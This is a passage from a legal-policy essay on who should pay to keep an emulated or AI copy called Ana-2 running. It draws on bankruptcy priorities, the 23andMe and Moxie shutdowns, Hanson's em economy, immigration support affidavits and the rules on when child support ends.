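A regulator could avoid predicting prices by requiring the full $824,000 at the start and returning whatever proved unnecessary. After the first payment and a year's interest, the fund would return to $824,000. If the host's price had fallen by 20 per cent, Ana-2 would need only $659,200, and the developer could take back $164,800. The developer would have to raise far more money at first, perhaps through a bond, but the developer rather than Ana-2 would bear the risk of a wrong forecast.

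## Support debts when the payer goes bankrupt

If the developer went bankrupt without having set aside enough money, Ana-2 would have to compete with the developer's other creditors for whatever was left. In the United States, a child whose father goes bankrupt has several advantages over his other creditors, but almost none of those advantages would help Ana-2.

### How bankruptcy law favours family support

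The debts that bankruptcy law favours are domestic support obligations. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 101*, a debt must meet four conditions to count as one:

- The creditor is the debtor's spouse, former spouse or child, the child's parent, guardian or responsible relative, or a government body.
- The debt is in the nature of alimony, maintenance or support, whatever the parties call it.
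- It rests, or could come to rest, on a separation agreement or divorce settlement, a court order or an official determination.
- Nobody has assigned it to a private party, unless the family did so voluntarily to have it collected.

A bankruptcy filing normally stops creditors from suing the debtor or collecting old debts. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 362* makes exceptions for support. A court can still decide who a child's father is or set the amount he owes, and a state can still withhold support from his income, intercept his tax refund or suspend his driving licence. If William Marotta had filed for bankruptcy in 2013, Kansas could have continued its paternity case against him.

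The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 507* ranks support first among unsecured claims, ahead of wages and taxes, when a trustee shares out the debtor's money. Within that rank, a family's own claim comes before one that it had to assign to the state. The priority covers only what the debtor owed on the day of filing. But the debtor still owes any missed payments that remain unpaid, as well as support that falls due later. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 523* excludes support from the discharge, the order that frees a bankrupt person from most remaining debts.

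Some creditors still get paid before the child. Adam Levitin explains in *Sorry to Break It to You Geniuses* (Credit Slips, 2025) that the priority list ranks only unsecured claims. A lender with a lien on the debtor's property takes that property, or its value, before the trustee pays anyone on the list. The trustee's costs also come before support if the trustee is handling assets that would otherwise go towards it.

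### Why these rules miss a developer

Ana-2 fails the first condition because she is not the developer's spouse, former spouse or child. In *Levin v Greco*, a 2008 bankruptcy ruling, an Illinois "child representative" argued that fees earned in a divorce case were a domestic support obligation. The judge held that they could not be, even though the work was for a child's benefit, because a child representative is not on the statute's list of creditors. A host that billed the developer for running Ana-2 would have a much weaker argument.

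A state could not solve the problem by paying for Ana-2 and then claiming the money back. Government bodies are on the list of creditors, but the debt must still be for the support of the debtor's spouse, former spouse or child, or of that child's parent.

Whether Ana-2 could be a creditor is also unclear. The Code defines a creditor as an "entity" with a claim, and defines entity to include persons, estates, trusts and governments. A trust set up for Ana-2 could therefore hold the claim for her even in a state that denies her personhood.

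Adding copies to the list would help only partly, because much of a child's protection depends on the debtor being human. The exception to discharge applies to "an individual debtor". A father goes on earning, so a debt that survives his bankruptcy may still be collectable ten years later. If a trustee sells the developer's assets and shuts the company down, there will be no later income to collect from. If the developer reorganises and stays in business, this exception would not stop it from discharging its debt for Ana-2's unpaid upkeep.

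A law declaring Ana-2 the *child* of whoever is responsible for her would be unfair if a court had also made Ana liable. Ana, as an individual, could never discharge the debt in bankruptcy, while the company that ordered the copy could.

### An insolvency with 375 copies

Suppose a larger developer than the one in the earlier examples fails while it is responsible for 375 copies. Their upkeep costs $9 million a year. The trustee sells the developer's assets for $50 million. A bank has a $40 million lien on all of them, and the trustee's costs are $3 million. That leaves $7 million for the copies and other unsecured creditors, who have claims of $60 million.

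If the copies are ordinary creditors, all creditors share the $7 million in proportion to their claims. The claims total $69 million, so each creditor receives about ten cents on the dollar. The table compares this result with two alternatives.

| Treatment of the copies | Copies receive | Other unsecured creditors receive | How long each copy could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary creditors | $0.9 million | $6.1 million | About five weeks |
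| First priority | $7 million | Nothing | Just over nine months |
| Separate trust fund | $9 million | $7 million | One year |

Even the smallest of these sums would store all 375 copies for ten years.

In the last row, the developer had put $9 million into the fund on top of the $50 million. If the $9 million had come out of the $50 million, only $41 million would be left for everyone else. The bank would take $40 million, the trustee would be $2 million short and the other unsecured creditors would get nothing. A trust fund protects the copies by moving the loss to other people, but those people can find out about the fund before they lend to or supply the developer.

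First priority is a less reliable protection, because its value depends on how much the developer has borrowed. If the bank's lien had been for $47 million, the bank and the trustee would have taken everything, leaving nothing for the copies despite their priority. A developer could cause this by offering its lender a lien on every computer it owned in exchange for cheaper loans.

The example also assumes a more generous priority than children get. The priority for child support covers only debts from before the filing, so a rule copied from it would pay hosts for past months but not future ones. Paying old debts makes sense for a child, because a mother who went without support probably spent her own money on food and rent and still has the child to look after. A host may have no further plans for Ana-2 once it is paid. A priority for copies should therefore cover future upkeep first. Hosts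 can protect themselves against arrears by taking a deposit.

Someone who pays another person's debt can often take over the creditor's claim, but under section 507 a person who takes over a support claim does not get its priority. If the same rule applied to copies, a bonding company that had guaranteed their upkeep and paid them their $9 million would become an ordinary creditor and recover about $0.9 million. It would charge the developer a higher fee to cover that risk. This seems fair, since the priority is meant to keep the copies running, and they would already have been paid.

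### A priority that may not come first

Congress recently tried to combine both kinds of protection for holders of stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of ordinary money. The GENIUS Act, which the president signed on 18 July 2025 (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2025, *The GENIUS Act*), requires issuers to hold reserves to back their tokens. If an issuer goes bankrupt and its reserves fall short, holders have "first priority" over other claims for the shortfall.

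Levitin argued that the holders would really come fifth, behind certain short-term lenders, whoever lends the company money to get through its bankruptcy, the lawyers and other professionals, and any bank or broker entitled to set its own claims against the assets it holds. Loans made during a bankruptcy would also endanger copies. If the developer in the example borrowed and spent another $5 million after filing, and the new lender got a lien ahead of the copies, the copies' $7 million would shrink to $2 million.

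Alexandra Steinberg Barrage, a reader of Levitin's post, objected that the act also keeps the reserves out of the bankrupt estate, so general creditors have no right to them. Levitin replied that this makes the act contradict itself. A priority only determines how a trustee divides the estate, so it can't apply to money outside the estate, and the court couldn't order a payment from that money. Yet the act applies the freeze on collection to the reserves. He thought they might remain untouched until the case ended or a judge lifted the freeze.

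Anyone drafting a trust fund for copies can learn from their disagreement. Ana-2's host would probably pause her long before a case like that ended, even if her fund was full. A statute should keep the fund out of the estate and exempt it from the freeze. The bank that holds it should be able to keep paying the host without asking a judge or the developer. (Levitin noted that under the stablecoin law, apparently only the bankrupt issuer can ask the court to let payments to holders begin.) The fund should also cover its own running costs, because nobody else will want to pay them.

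### When a nursing home fails

A child's claim to support is for money, but Ana-2 also needs someone to look after her while the court decides what each creditor gets. The bankruptcy rules for failed hospitals and nursing homes, which Congress extended in 2005, are a closer model for this.

When a care business files for bankruptcy, the U.S. Code's *Appointment of Patient Care Ombudsman* (2023) requires the court to order the appointment of an ombudsman within 30 days, unless it finds that the patients don't need one. The ombudsman monitors the quality of care and represents the patients. This work includes interviewing patients, doctors and other staff, according to the U.S. Trustee Program (2008), which oversees the bankruptcy system. If the business closes, the trustee must use "best efforts" to move patients to a suitable facility nearby that offers similar services, according to the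 American Bankruptcy Institute's list of patient protections. A procedural rule published by the institute normally requires at least 14 days' notice of the move to the patient, the ombudsman and any family contact.

The cost of closing the business and moving its patients is an administrative expense, which ranks directly below family support and ahead of wages, taxes and ordinary debts. This is a better model for copies than the support priority in one respect, because it covers costs that arise after the filing.

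These rules don't guarantee a good outcome. *What About the Patients?*, an article in a bankruptcy journal, describes a closure that may have been best for the estate and some of its creditors but meant unexpected moves for 63 residents of a long-term care facility. The trustee also only has to try to find residents another home, so they aren't guaranteed a place if no other home has room.

The host is the company most like a nursing home. If Ana-2's host failed, its creditors would want to sell the computers, and the buyer would presumably expect them to be blank. Under a rule like the one for nursing homes, the trustee would first have to find another host and tell Ana-2, her representative and perhaps Ana. Running 375 copies during a 14-day notice period would cost about $350,000, while storing them for the same period would cost about $3,500. If money was very short, the trustee could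 therefore pause the copies once they had read the notice and had a few days to object.

An ombudsman for copies would find inspections harder than an ombudsman for patients does. Anyone can walk through a nursing home and see whether the residents are clean and fed, but someone inspecting a host would need access to the running copies and the technical skill to tell whether the host had slowed them down or cut their memory. The ombudsman should also interview the copies without the host being able to read the conversation.

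None of this applies to hosts at present. The Code's definition of a health care business covers long-term care institutions that mainly offer "room, board, laundry, or personal assistance", and Ana-2's lawyer could argue that a host gives her room and board. But a patient must be an "individual", and a judge would be unlikely to read both terms broadly enough to cover a data centre and a digital copy.

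### Selling a copy to pay creditors

The developer's trustee might want to sell Ana-2, since a trustee has to raise money for creditors and a working copy might be among the developer's most valuable assets. The Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets and copyrighted works, so a trustee could try to sell an AI system's weights as either. An emulated human is a harder case, because the developer may have only a licence to use Ana's scan. But as long as the law does not recognise Ana-2 as a person, the trustee can at least argue that her data can be sold.

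The sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe is the closest real example. The company filed for bankruptcy in St. Louis in March 2025, after a data breach that affected about 7 million customers, according to WashU Law's *Neil Richards to Act as the Consumer Privacy Ombudsman in 23andMe Bankruptcy*. Its main asset was genetic data from 15 million people. Bloomberg Government's *DNA Data of 15 Million People Up for Sale After 23andMe Demise* describes the conflict this created between getting the highest price for creditors and protecting customers' privacy.

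Since 2005, courts have been able to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman in such cases. 23andMe at first said it would not seek one. White and Williams' *Data for Sale* explains that this position had a legal basis, because the Code requires an ombudsman's report only for certain sales of "personally identifiable information". The statutory definition lists names, addresses, telephone numbers, card numbers and other identifying details, but does not mention genetic data.

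The company then proposed its own customer data representative, but on 29 April it agreed to an ombudsman instead. Guerrini and McGuire (2025), in *The 23andMe Bankruptcy*, report that the ombudsman was to examine the buyer's data security, the sale's costs and benefits for customers, and whether the sale was consistent with the company's privacy promises. The court appointed Neil Richards, a law professor. His report ran to more than 200 pages, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025).

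Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025) reported that Richards could not "conclude with certainty" that the sale fitted the privacy policy, and that he recommended 23andMe first get "separate, affirmative consent" from customers. As ombudsman, he could only advise the judge. A group of 28 state attorneys general had argued that the company should not be able to sell the data at all, according to IAPP's *US officials question 23andMe's ability to navigate data protection during bankruptcy*. TTAM Research Institute, the nonprofit of 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki, outbid the drug company Regeneron and bought the business for $305 million, according to ElevenFlo's *23andMe Chapter 11 Deep Dive*.

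The privacy rules would give Ana little protection. They cover information that people give a company to obtain a product or service for "personal, family, or household purposes", so a scan she gave for a medical study would probably fall outside them. They also concern the customer who supplied the data, not Ana-2, who would herself be the data being sold.

Richards's recommendation is a better starting point. A trustee could ask for consent from both Ana, whose memories the buyer would acquire, and Ana-2, whose life the buyer would control. Ana-2's consent would mean little if her only alternative were deletion, so she should be able to refuse a buyer and go into storage until another appears.

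### What a buyer should take on

A trustee will often try to sell assets free of the bankrupt company's old debts, as 23andMe planned to do. Buyers pay more if they don't risk facing claims they never agreed to. It would be reasonable to let a buyer take Ana-2 without the debt for her unpaid upkeep from before the sale, since most of it is owed to her old host.

Future upkeep is different because a bankrupt developer will soon have nothing to contribute, whereas a solvent developer that sells a copy can remain liable alongside the buyer. If the buyer of a bankrupt developer's copy did not take on the duty either, nobody would owe Ana-2 upkeep. The duty would matter most once she stopped being useful, because until then a buyer that wants her labour will pay to run her anyway.

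Requiring the buyer to maintain a copy would lower the sale price, and creditors would object. A bidder might offer $50,000 for a copy it could delete at will but only $20,000 for one it had to maintain. Creditors would gain the extra $30,000 if the buyer were free to abandon the copy, but they have no better claim to that money than the developer had, if the developer owed the copy upkeep before going bankrupt. For the same reason, a judge should consider whether a bidder can afford the copies' upkeep as well as the size of its bid. The highest offer may come from a buyer that plans to run each copy a thousand times.

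Buyers would choose the most profitable copies and leave the rest without bids. Trustees can usually abandon property that costs more to keep than it would sell for, and for a copy this could mean deletion. A court could instead take the cost of storing the unsold copies out of the price paid for the others. Storing 300 of them would cost $72,000 a year, which a single good sale might cover.

### What happened to Moxie

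These protections all depend on a court, but a company can close without one. Embodied, an American company, made Moxie, a $799 talking robot for children aged five to ten. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that in December 2024 Embodied told customers it was shutting down and their robots would probably stop working within days. After an investor withdrew from a funding round at the last minute, the company could no longer pay for the cloud AI system that Moxie needed a constant connection to.

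In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied wrote of its coming "dissolution" and did not mention a bankruptcy filing. It offered no refunds and noted that its terms let it end the service at any time without notice. It promised to delete users' personal data when it dissolved, unless somebody bought the company, in which case the buyer would get the data and decide how to use it. Embodied also supplied a letter to help parents explain the news to their children.

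Embodied told owners that nobody could replicate its cloud service at home, but soon afterwards it released OpenMoxie, software that let them run a rough equivalent. In the letter announcing it, *OpenMoxie Release*, the company warned that its servers would stop by 30 January. Owners had to install a final update before then, and Embodied could not help them if something went wrong. *Rip Moxie* (Jonas, Tanaka and Su, 2026) studied the company's messages and owners' online reactions, and concluded that the emotional and technical burdens of the shutdown had fallen on parents.

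The children were upset, but there is no reason to think Moxie had interests of its own. Still, the rescue shows that a copy's data may be useless without the software that runs it. If a developer used its own program to run Ana-2 and nobody saved that program, even a perfect backup of her mind would be unusable. The developer should therefore deposit the program with a public archive while it still has engineers. Publishing the program, as Embodied did, would be less dangerous than publishing Ana-2's data, which would let strangers run her.

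In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of distressed children and asked who was responsible. Participants most often blamed the company, but also named parents, developers, marketers and the government. They split almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue after a shutdown. One suggested that customers pay $10 a month to keep the robot going, while another asked how a bankrupt company could fund anything. The sample is small and none of the questions concerned a robot with a mind, so the survey is weak evidence of what the public would want for Ana-2.

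Yang and colleagues suggest that regulators require a company to have insurance, an escrow fund or a documented transition plan before it sells such a product. For copies, the money should become available as soon as the developer misses a payment or announces that it is closing, even if no one has filed for bankruptcy. A developer's promise to preserve its copies would not be enough, since even Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights is guaranteed only for the company's lifetime.

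## Copies that are able to work

Unlike a young child, Ana-2 can work, so even a solvent developer might refuse to pay her host and argue that she can earn the $2,000 a month herself. Few adults with her abilities could make their parents support them. But a skilled copy can run out of money. Competition from other copies may push her wages down to the host's price, or her wages may legally belong to somebody else.

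### Hanson's economy of copied workers

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) describes how copied minds might support themselves through work. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer when someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and belongings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to have a life worth living, given its likely wages and any money it started with. If wages were high enough, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and begin in debt.

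She could apply the same reasoning to each further copy. The copies would compete with one another for work, so the wages of contract lawyers would fall to the least she would accept on a copy's behalf. A few lawyers who reasoned this way would be enough to lower wages this far, since each could supply any number of copies.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) extends the argument to an economy of "ems", his word for emulations. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation, in which people usually create ems to fill jobs. Once a thousand scanned people are competing for work and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available, he expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. At Ana's prices, those wages would be at most about $8,000 a month, and possibly not much more than $2,000.

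A copy that started in debt could be unable to ever repay it. Suppose Ana-2 earned $2,100 a month, spent $2,000 of it on upkeep, and owed $12,000 at 10 per cent interest a year. The interest would take the remaining $100 each month, so the debt would never shrink. Parents cannot bill a child for the cost of its birth, and a law for copies should likewise stop the developer from charging Ana-2 for making her.

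Hanson expects ems to become less flexible with age and to lose their jobs to younger ones after a few centuries of experience. They could then retire cheaply by running very slowly. In an example from Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year. An em with $10 in savings could run at a thousandth of that speed for 10 cents a year, which its savings would earn at 1 per cent interest.

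Ana-2 would need more because of her storage costs. At a thousandth of normal speed, she would experience less than nine hours a year, and her computation would cost about $2 a month on top of the $20 for storage. If her savings earned 3 per cent after inflation, about $9,060 would pay for both forever, only about $800 more than for storage alone.

Slowing down helps a copy with savings, but not one that lives on its wages. At half speed, Ana-2 would do half as much work in a month and presumably earn half as much. If her wages don't cover her computation at full speed, they won't at any lower speed either.

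Shulman and Bostrom suggest that whoever controls the hardware could erase an obsolete mind and immediately replace it with the newest version, which would earn more on the same machine. Minds that could live for a very long time would then usually die young unless somebody subsidised them.

### Why consent is weak protection

Hanson's lawyer agrees to every copy, and each copy remembers agreeing. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent, but they don't think consent is enough. If employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself until the copies formed "an enormous exploited underclass", even though every one of them had consented.

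Hanson predicted this kind of selection in his 1994 essay. He expected investors who lend to new copies to look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, because those people would be the most likely to repay. He didn't think this would be bad for the copies, since they would value life even when it was hard.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the selection would go much further. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on the blog Bet On It, he argues that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics with little personal life, and could threaten them with pain or death. Employers rarely hurt free workers because the workers would quit, but a copy might have no way to quit. In a follow-up on the same blog, he adds that an employer could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see how much they achieved, and then demand the same of all the others.

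Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine, physical work. He thinks ems are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates by torture. He had claimed only that there was no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves, not that they would be free.

His comparison doesn't fully answer Caplan, because highly productive people today can resign. An employer that pays Ana-2's host also doesn't need to hurt her, since it can stop paying. Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* treats control over one's pain, actions and income as separate property rights. Ana-2 could control her pain and actions and still do whatever her employer wanted because she didn't control her income.

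Slate Star Codex also raises the possibility that employers could control their workers' reward centres. Ana-2 might then sincerely want to work all the time and not want a better bargain. A minimum level of support that she cannot sign away would protect her better than a consent form, but she would also need a rule against tampering with her mind.

### What AI copies might earn

Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive before other kinds of AI were halfway to human ability. That now looks unlikely, since nobody has emulated a human brain and AI systems can already do a good deal of skilled work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in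 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent.

A copy that can complete two in five projects to a professional standard could probably earn money, although the index doesn't measure profit. A client might not know in advance which projects would succeed, and competition between identical copies would lower the price of the work.

The same results suggest that a copy could quickly become obsolete. Anthropic's table gives about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If running costs were similar, a client would have little reason to hire a copy of either once Fable 5.2 was available. If a court estimated an AI copy's earning power on the day the developer made it, that estimate could be badly wrong within a year.

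Ana and Ana-2 would both have to compete with these systems and with other copies of Ana. Epoch AI considers it highly plausible that AI will push human wages below subsistence level in the long run. If that happened, Ana could not make up the shortfall in Ana-2's wages, because her own wages would not cover her basic needs.

### Wages that a copy cannot keep

Suppose Ana-2 finds work that pays $3,000 a month. That is enough to pay her host, but only if the money is hers. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that under current law AI systems generally cannot own or transfer assets. The statutes denying personhood to AI might encourage a court to treat Ana-2 the same way. If it did, the $3,000 would go to the developer or whoever else ran her.

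The law would then make her as dependent as a small child, however skilled she was. A developer that keeps her wages cannot fairly argue that she should support herself. Her ability to work is a reason to charge the developer, because it shows that the developer has the money.

One solution is to let copies own property. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) considers giving AI systems a form of legal personhood like a company's, so that they could sign contracts, own property and appear in court. It also mentions a proposal by Greenblatt and Fish to offer AI systems money in safety-related negotiations. That proposal works only if the person making the offer can pay. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) cites Salib and Goldstein, who argue for similar economic rights.

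*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and that these rights should be as inalienable as a human's right to bodily integrity. If Ana-2 owned her computer, she would pay no rent, but she would still need electricity and repairs. Creditors could not take an inalienable computer, but she could not sell or mortgage it to get through a bad year. Somebody would also have to buy it for her, so the developer might pay a large sum at the start instead of $2,000 a month.

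A trust would be a smaller change. A trustee could own Ana-2's wages and spend them only on her upkeep and whatever else she asked for. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* suggests limited permission to spend other people's money may be the most current law can reasonably offer an AI.

Bostrom and Shulman point out that companies would have less reason to train new models if every instance could sell the valuable intellectual property it contains. This is one good argument for letting AI developers keep part of a copy's earnings, but only from what remains after paying for the copy's upkeep.

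### The immigration sponsor's duty

American immigration law already makes some people support adults who are able to work. Someone who brings a spouse to the United States normally has to sign an affidavit of support, Form I-864. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements for sponsor's affidavit of support*, the affidavit is a contract binding the sponsor to keep the immigrant's income at or above 125 per cent of the federal poverty line.

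The promise lasts until the immigrant becomes a citizen or has credit for 40 quarters of work, which usually takes ten years, according to the State Department's *Step 4*. Under the form's terms, it also ends if the sponsor or the immigrant dies or if the immigrant leaves the country permanently, but not if they divorce.

The law's purpose is to keep immigrants from depending on public money, so an agency that pays an immigrant certain means-tested benefits can recover the cost from the sponsor. The immigrant can also sue the sponsor for support.

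A sponsor must prove that they can afford all this, normally with tax returns for the past three years. The required income rises with the size of their household and the number of other immigrants they sponsor. If they earn too little, someone else can sign as well and become jointly and severally liable.

A similar affidavit would suit copies. The developer would sign it before the host started Ana-2, and would have to show more income for each additional copy it ordered. Because the contract would be with the government, an official could enforce it even in a state where Ana-2 could not sue.

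### Liu v. Mund

Timothy Mund, an American, married Wenfang Liu in China. Two years later he signed the affidavit so that she could move to the United States with him, and they divorced two years after that. A Wisconsin court ordered him to pay her $500 a month for a year, as long as she applied for at least four jobs a month and found none. Mund had promised more in the affidavit, about $13,500 a year, but he refused to pay that because Liu was not looking for work. She sued him in federal court, where the trial judge agreed with Mund that she had to look for a job to keep her claim.

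The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that part of the ruling. Posner (2012), in *Wenfang Liu v. Timothy Mund*, acknowledged that contract law usually expects people to limit their own losses, and the Justice Department had urged the court to apply that rule. He rejected it for these reasons:

- The affidavit lists the events that end the sponsor's duty, and failing to look for work is not one of them.
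- The duty exists to protect taxpayers and charitable donors. Only the sponsor would gain from a new excuse.
- A nearly unconditional promise makes people more careful about whom they sponsor.
- The support is so meagre that an immigrant has a strong incentive to work anyway.
- Someone who doesn't want a job can easily put employers off, so forcing her to apply would achieve little.

Posner conceded that the support acts as "a heavy tax on earned income". If Liu took a job that paid $15,000 a year, she would lose the $13,500 in support and be only $1,500 better off. The American Bar Association has published advice that lawyers should warn sponsors that an immigrant could quit a job and then sue for support.

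In *Kumar v. Kumar*, a California appeals court also found no duty to seek work. NIWAP's *Kumar vs. Kumar Success in Court* predicts that the ruling will help immigrants whose spouses have abused them, because trauma can make finding a job particularly hard.

In October 2012, the trial judge in *Liu, Wenfang v. Mund, Timothy* (Conley, 2012) added up the gap between Liu's income and 125 per cent of the poverty line for each period and found that Mund owed $49,290.32. He ordered Mund to keep paying until one of the events in the affidavit occurred.

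*Liu* doesn't establish that capable adults have a general right to support. Posner was interpreting a statute and a form that did not mention looking for work, and he noted that the government could have revised the form. The Wisconsin divorce court had required the same woman to look for work, in line with state law.

Some of his reasons apply even more strongly to a developer, which can study Ana's employment record before deciding to copy her. The argument about meagre support is weaker, because $2,000 a month would run Ana-2 at full speed and she might be content with that. But a duty to seek work would be far more dangerous for Ana-2 than for Liu. If the developer were the only company able to employ her, it could offer her a job with terrible hours and stop paying for her upkeep if she refused.

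### Three designs for Ana-2

A legislature could impose no duty on the developer, require it to pay Ana-2's upkeep for a start-up period, or require it to top up her earnings to a set minimum. The table shows what the developer would have to pay over five years under each option, assuming that the start-up period lasts a year, the minimum is $2,000 a month and Ana-2 starts work in her fourth month.

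| Ana-2's work | No duty | Start-up period | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| She earns $3,000 a month | Nothing | $24,000 | $6,000 |
| She earns $1,200 a month | Nothing | $24,000 | $51,600 |
| She brings in $3,000 a month, but the developer keeps it | Nothing | $24,000 | $120,000 |

If no one had a duty to pay for Ana-2's upkeep, the host could pause her before her first job interview. An employer might lend her the money for the first few months, but she would then start work in debt to the company that could switch her off.

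A start-up period would solve this problem and would be simple to run, because nobody would have to check her income. She could also save her wages. At $1,200 a month, she would have $10,800 by the end of the year, enough to cover her shortfall of $800 a month for just over another year, or to retire at a thousandth of normal speed. But a fixed period would not help a copy that lost its job in the second year. It would also not help a copy whose wages went to the developer, because that copy could save nothing.

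The floor is the best of the three because the developer pays least when Ana-2 earns a good living and most when she has no income. Even in the last row of the table, the developer would receive $171,000 from her work and pay $120,000 for her upkeep. The developer could reduce that payment by letting her keep her wages.

A simple floor has the fault Posner noticed. Ana-2 would gain nothing by earning $1,200, because the developer's payment would fall by the same amount. A legislature could instead reduce the payment by 50 cents for every dollar she earned. With a wage of $1,200, she would get $1,400 from the developer and have $2,600 in total. The developer would pay $600 a month more than under the simple floor, but Ana-2 would have a reason to look for better work.

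Top-ups can also subsidise employers who underpay. A company might offer Ana-2 $500 a month, knowing the developer would pay the rest of her upkeep. Bostrom and Shulman think minimum-wage laws may eventually have to apply to workers who run on computers. A minimum of about $11.50 an hour would let Ana-2 cover her upkeep with a 40-hour week.

The floor should apply to each copy, because the developer can sharply reduce Ana-2's earning power by ordering more copies. If 1,024 copies competed for the same jobs and drove the wage down from $3,000 to $1,200, the developer would owe $819,200 a month even under the simple version. It would have a strong reason to stop ordering copies while the existing ones still had enough work.

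## When a duty of support ends

If the developer had to top up Ana-2's earnings, it would want to know for how long. Child support eventually ends, and the law has several ways of deciding when. All of them rest on the assumption that the child will go on living afterwards on wages, savings or public benefits, but Ana-2 would stop running as soon as nobody paid her host.

### Birthdays and emancipation

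The simplest rule ends the duty at a fixed age, because nobody has to investigate whether the child still needs the money. In New York, parents must support a child until 21, a duty that the court in *Matter of Cellamare v Lakeman* called "a matter of fundamental public policy".

Support can also end earlier through emancipation, when the law treats a child as independent. In New York, a child who becomes economically independent or rejects the parents' authority may count as emancipated, which suspends the parents' duty. In *In re Roe v. Doe* (1971), the state's highest court sided with a father whose daughter had chosen to live outside his control, distinguishing him from a father who "casts his helpless daughter upon the world".

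New Jersey once had no fixed age at which child support ended. The court in *Schumm v. Schumm* treated reaching adulthood only as initial evidence that a child was independent, and the other side could rebut it. Since February 2017, a state statute has ended support at 19 unless a request or a court order extends it, and at 23 at the latest.

Some children never become able to earn a living. In *Ex parte Brewington* (1983), the Alabama Supreme Court recognised a limited duty to support permanently disabled children after they grow up, according to Midpage's *Christopher v. Christopher* (2013).

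### Paying for college

American states disagree about whether parents must support an adult child through college. In New Jersey's leading case, *Newburgh v. Arrigo* (1982), the state's Supreme Court identified college as a necessity. Under its test, as the New Jersey Courts summarise it, a judge considers the cost and type of education, what the family expected, both parents' resources, the child's aptitude and the financial aid available.

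In *D.A. v. R.C.* (2018), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey heard the case of a boy who finished high school two years early and went to college in New York City, near his mother's home. She earned about $85,000 a year and his father about $280,000. The trial judge ordered the father to pay $383 a week, plus 77 per cent of any college costs left after loans and grants. That percentage matches his share of the parents' combined income. The appeal judges upheld the order and noted that New Jersey does not treat a full-time student under 23 as emancipated.

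Alabama used to have a similar rule. A judge ordered Carolyn Christopher to pay a quarter of her son's college expenses after her former husband applied shortly before the son turned 19, the state's age of majority. In October 2013 the Alabama Supreme Court reversed the order and overruled the 1989 decision it relied on. According to Justia's *Christopher v. Christopher* (2013), the court reasoned that "child" ordinarily means a minor and that judges cannot add what a statute leaves out. Her former husband argued that the legislature had accepted the 1989 decision by not changing it for 24 years, but the court held that legislative silence cannot amend a statute. Two justices dissented, according to the Alabama State Bar's *Supreme Court Overturns Bayliss* (2013).

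A law for copies should follow the lesson from Alabama and state expressly when support ends. If a statute simply gave copies the rights of a child, a court could decide that those rights stop at majority. Ana-2 was never a minor, so she might never be entitled to support.

### The music teacher who was 33

Italian courts ask whether an adult child can earn a living. *Ordinanza 14 agosto 2020, n. 17183*, a ruling by Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, concerned a 33-year-old music teacher who worked on temporary contracts. His 60-year-old father had closed his hardware shop and moved back in with his own elderly mother. A local court had cut the father's payments from €300 to €200 a month, and the Florence appeal court then ended them. The teacher's mother appealed, arguing that her son would not be independent until he had a stable post that matched his aspirations.

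The Corte di Cassazione disagreed. In its view, support pays for an education and for the time a person normally needs to find a place in society. It ends once the child has work that offers a real prospect of independence, or has had the chance to qualify for paid work and not taken it. It also ends if the child joins another household, whereas a Kansas court, in *Schoby*, refused to hold that a son's marriage automatically ended support. The Italian court added that courts should become stricter as the child gets older, since endless support would let people who are no longer young live off their ageing parents.

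The judges then went further and held that maintenance ends at majority unless the adult child proves that they are still studying or looking for work. Russo (2020), in *Figli maggiorenni e mantenimento*, objected that this rule was new and that the civil code does not support it. The article the judges relied on governs how parents pay an adult child after a separation, while the articles that create the duty do not distinguish between minors and adults. Her reading of the code is persuasive, but the Corte di Cassazione again put the burden of proof on the person claiming support in *Sentenza n. 26875 del 20/09/2023* (2023).

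Apart from maintenance, close relatives in Italy owe one another *alimenti*, a smaller duty that covers basic needs. The Florence judges observed that this duty never expires. Someone who supports himself for a few years and then loses his job cannot claim maintenance again, but he can still claim *alimenti*.

### Why calendar age fits a copy poorly

One writer on legal personhood for digital minds asks whether a company that creates such a mind would owe it the upbringing that parents owe a child. New York's Family Court Act treats a child under 18 as neglected if a parent or guardian who can afford it fails to supply "adequate food, clothing, shelter or education". For a digital mind, food and shelter would presumably mean electricity and computing power.

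New York also forbids most work by children under 14, with exceptions that include child performers and berry pickers. If the idea were applied literally, a company could not offer its AI to customers until 14 years after making it, unless an exception applied. AI systems do not currently last that long. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in its version name.

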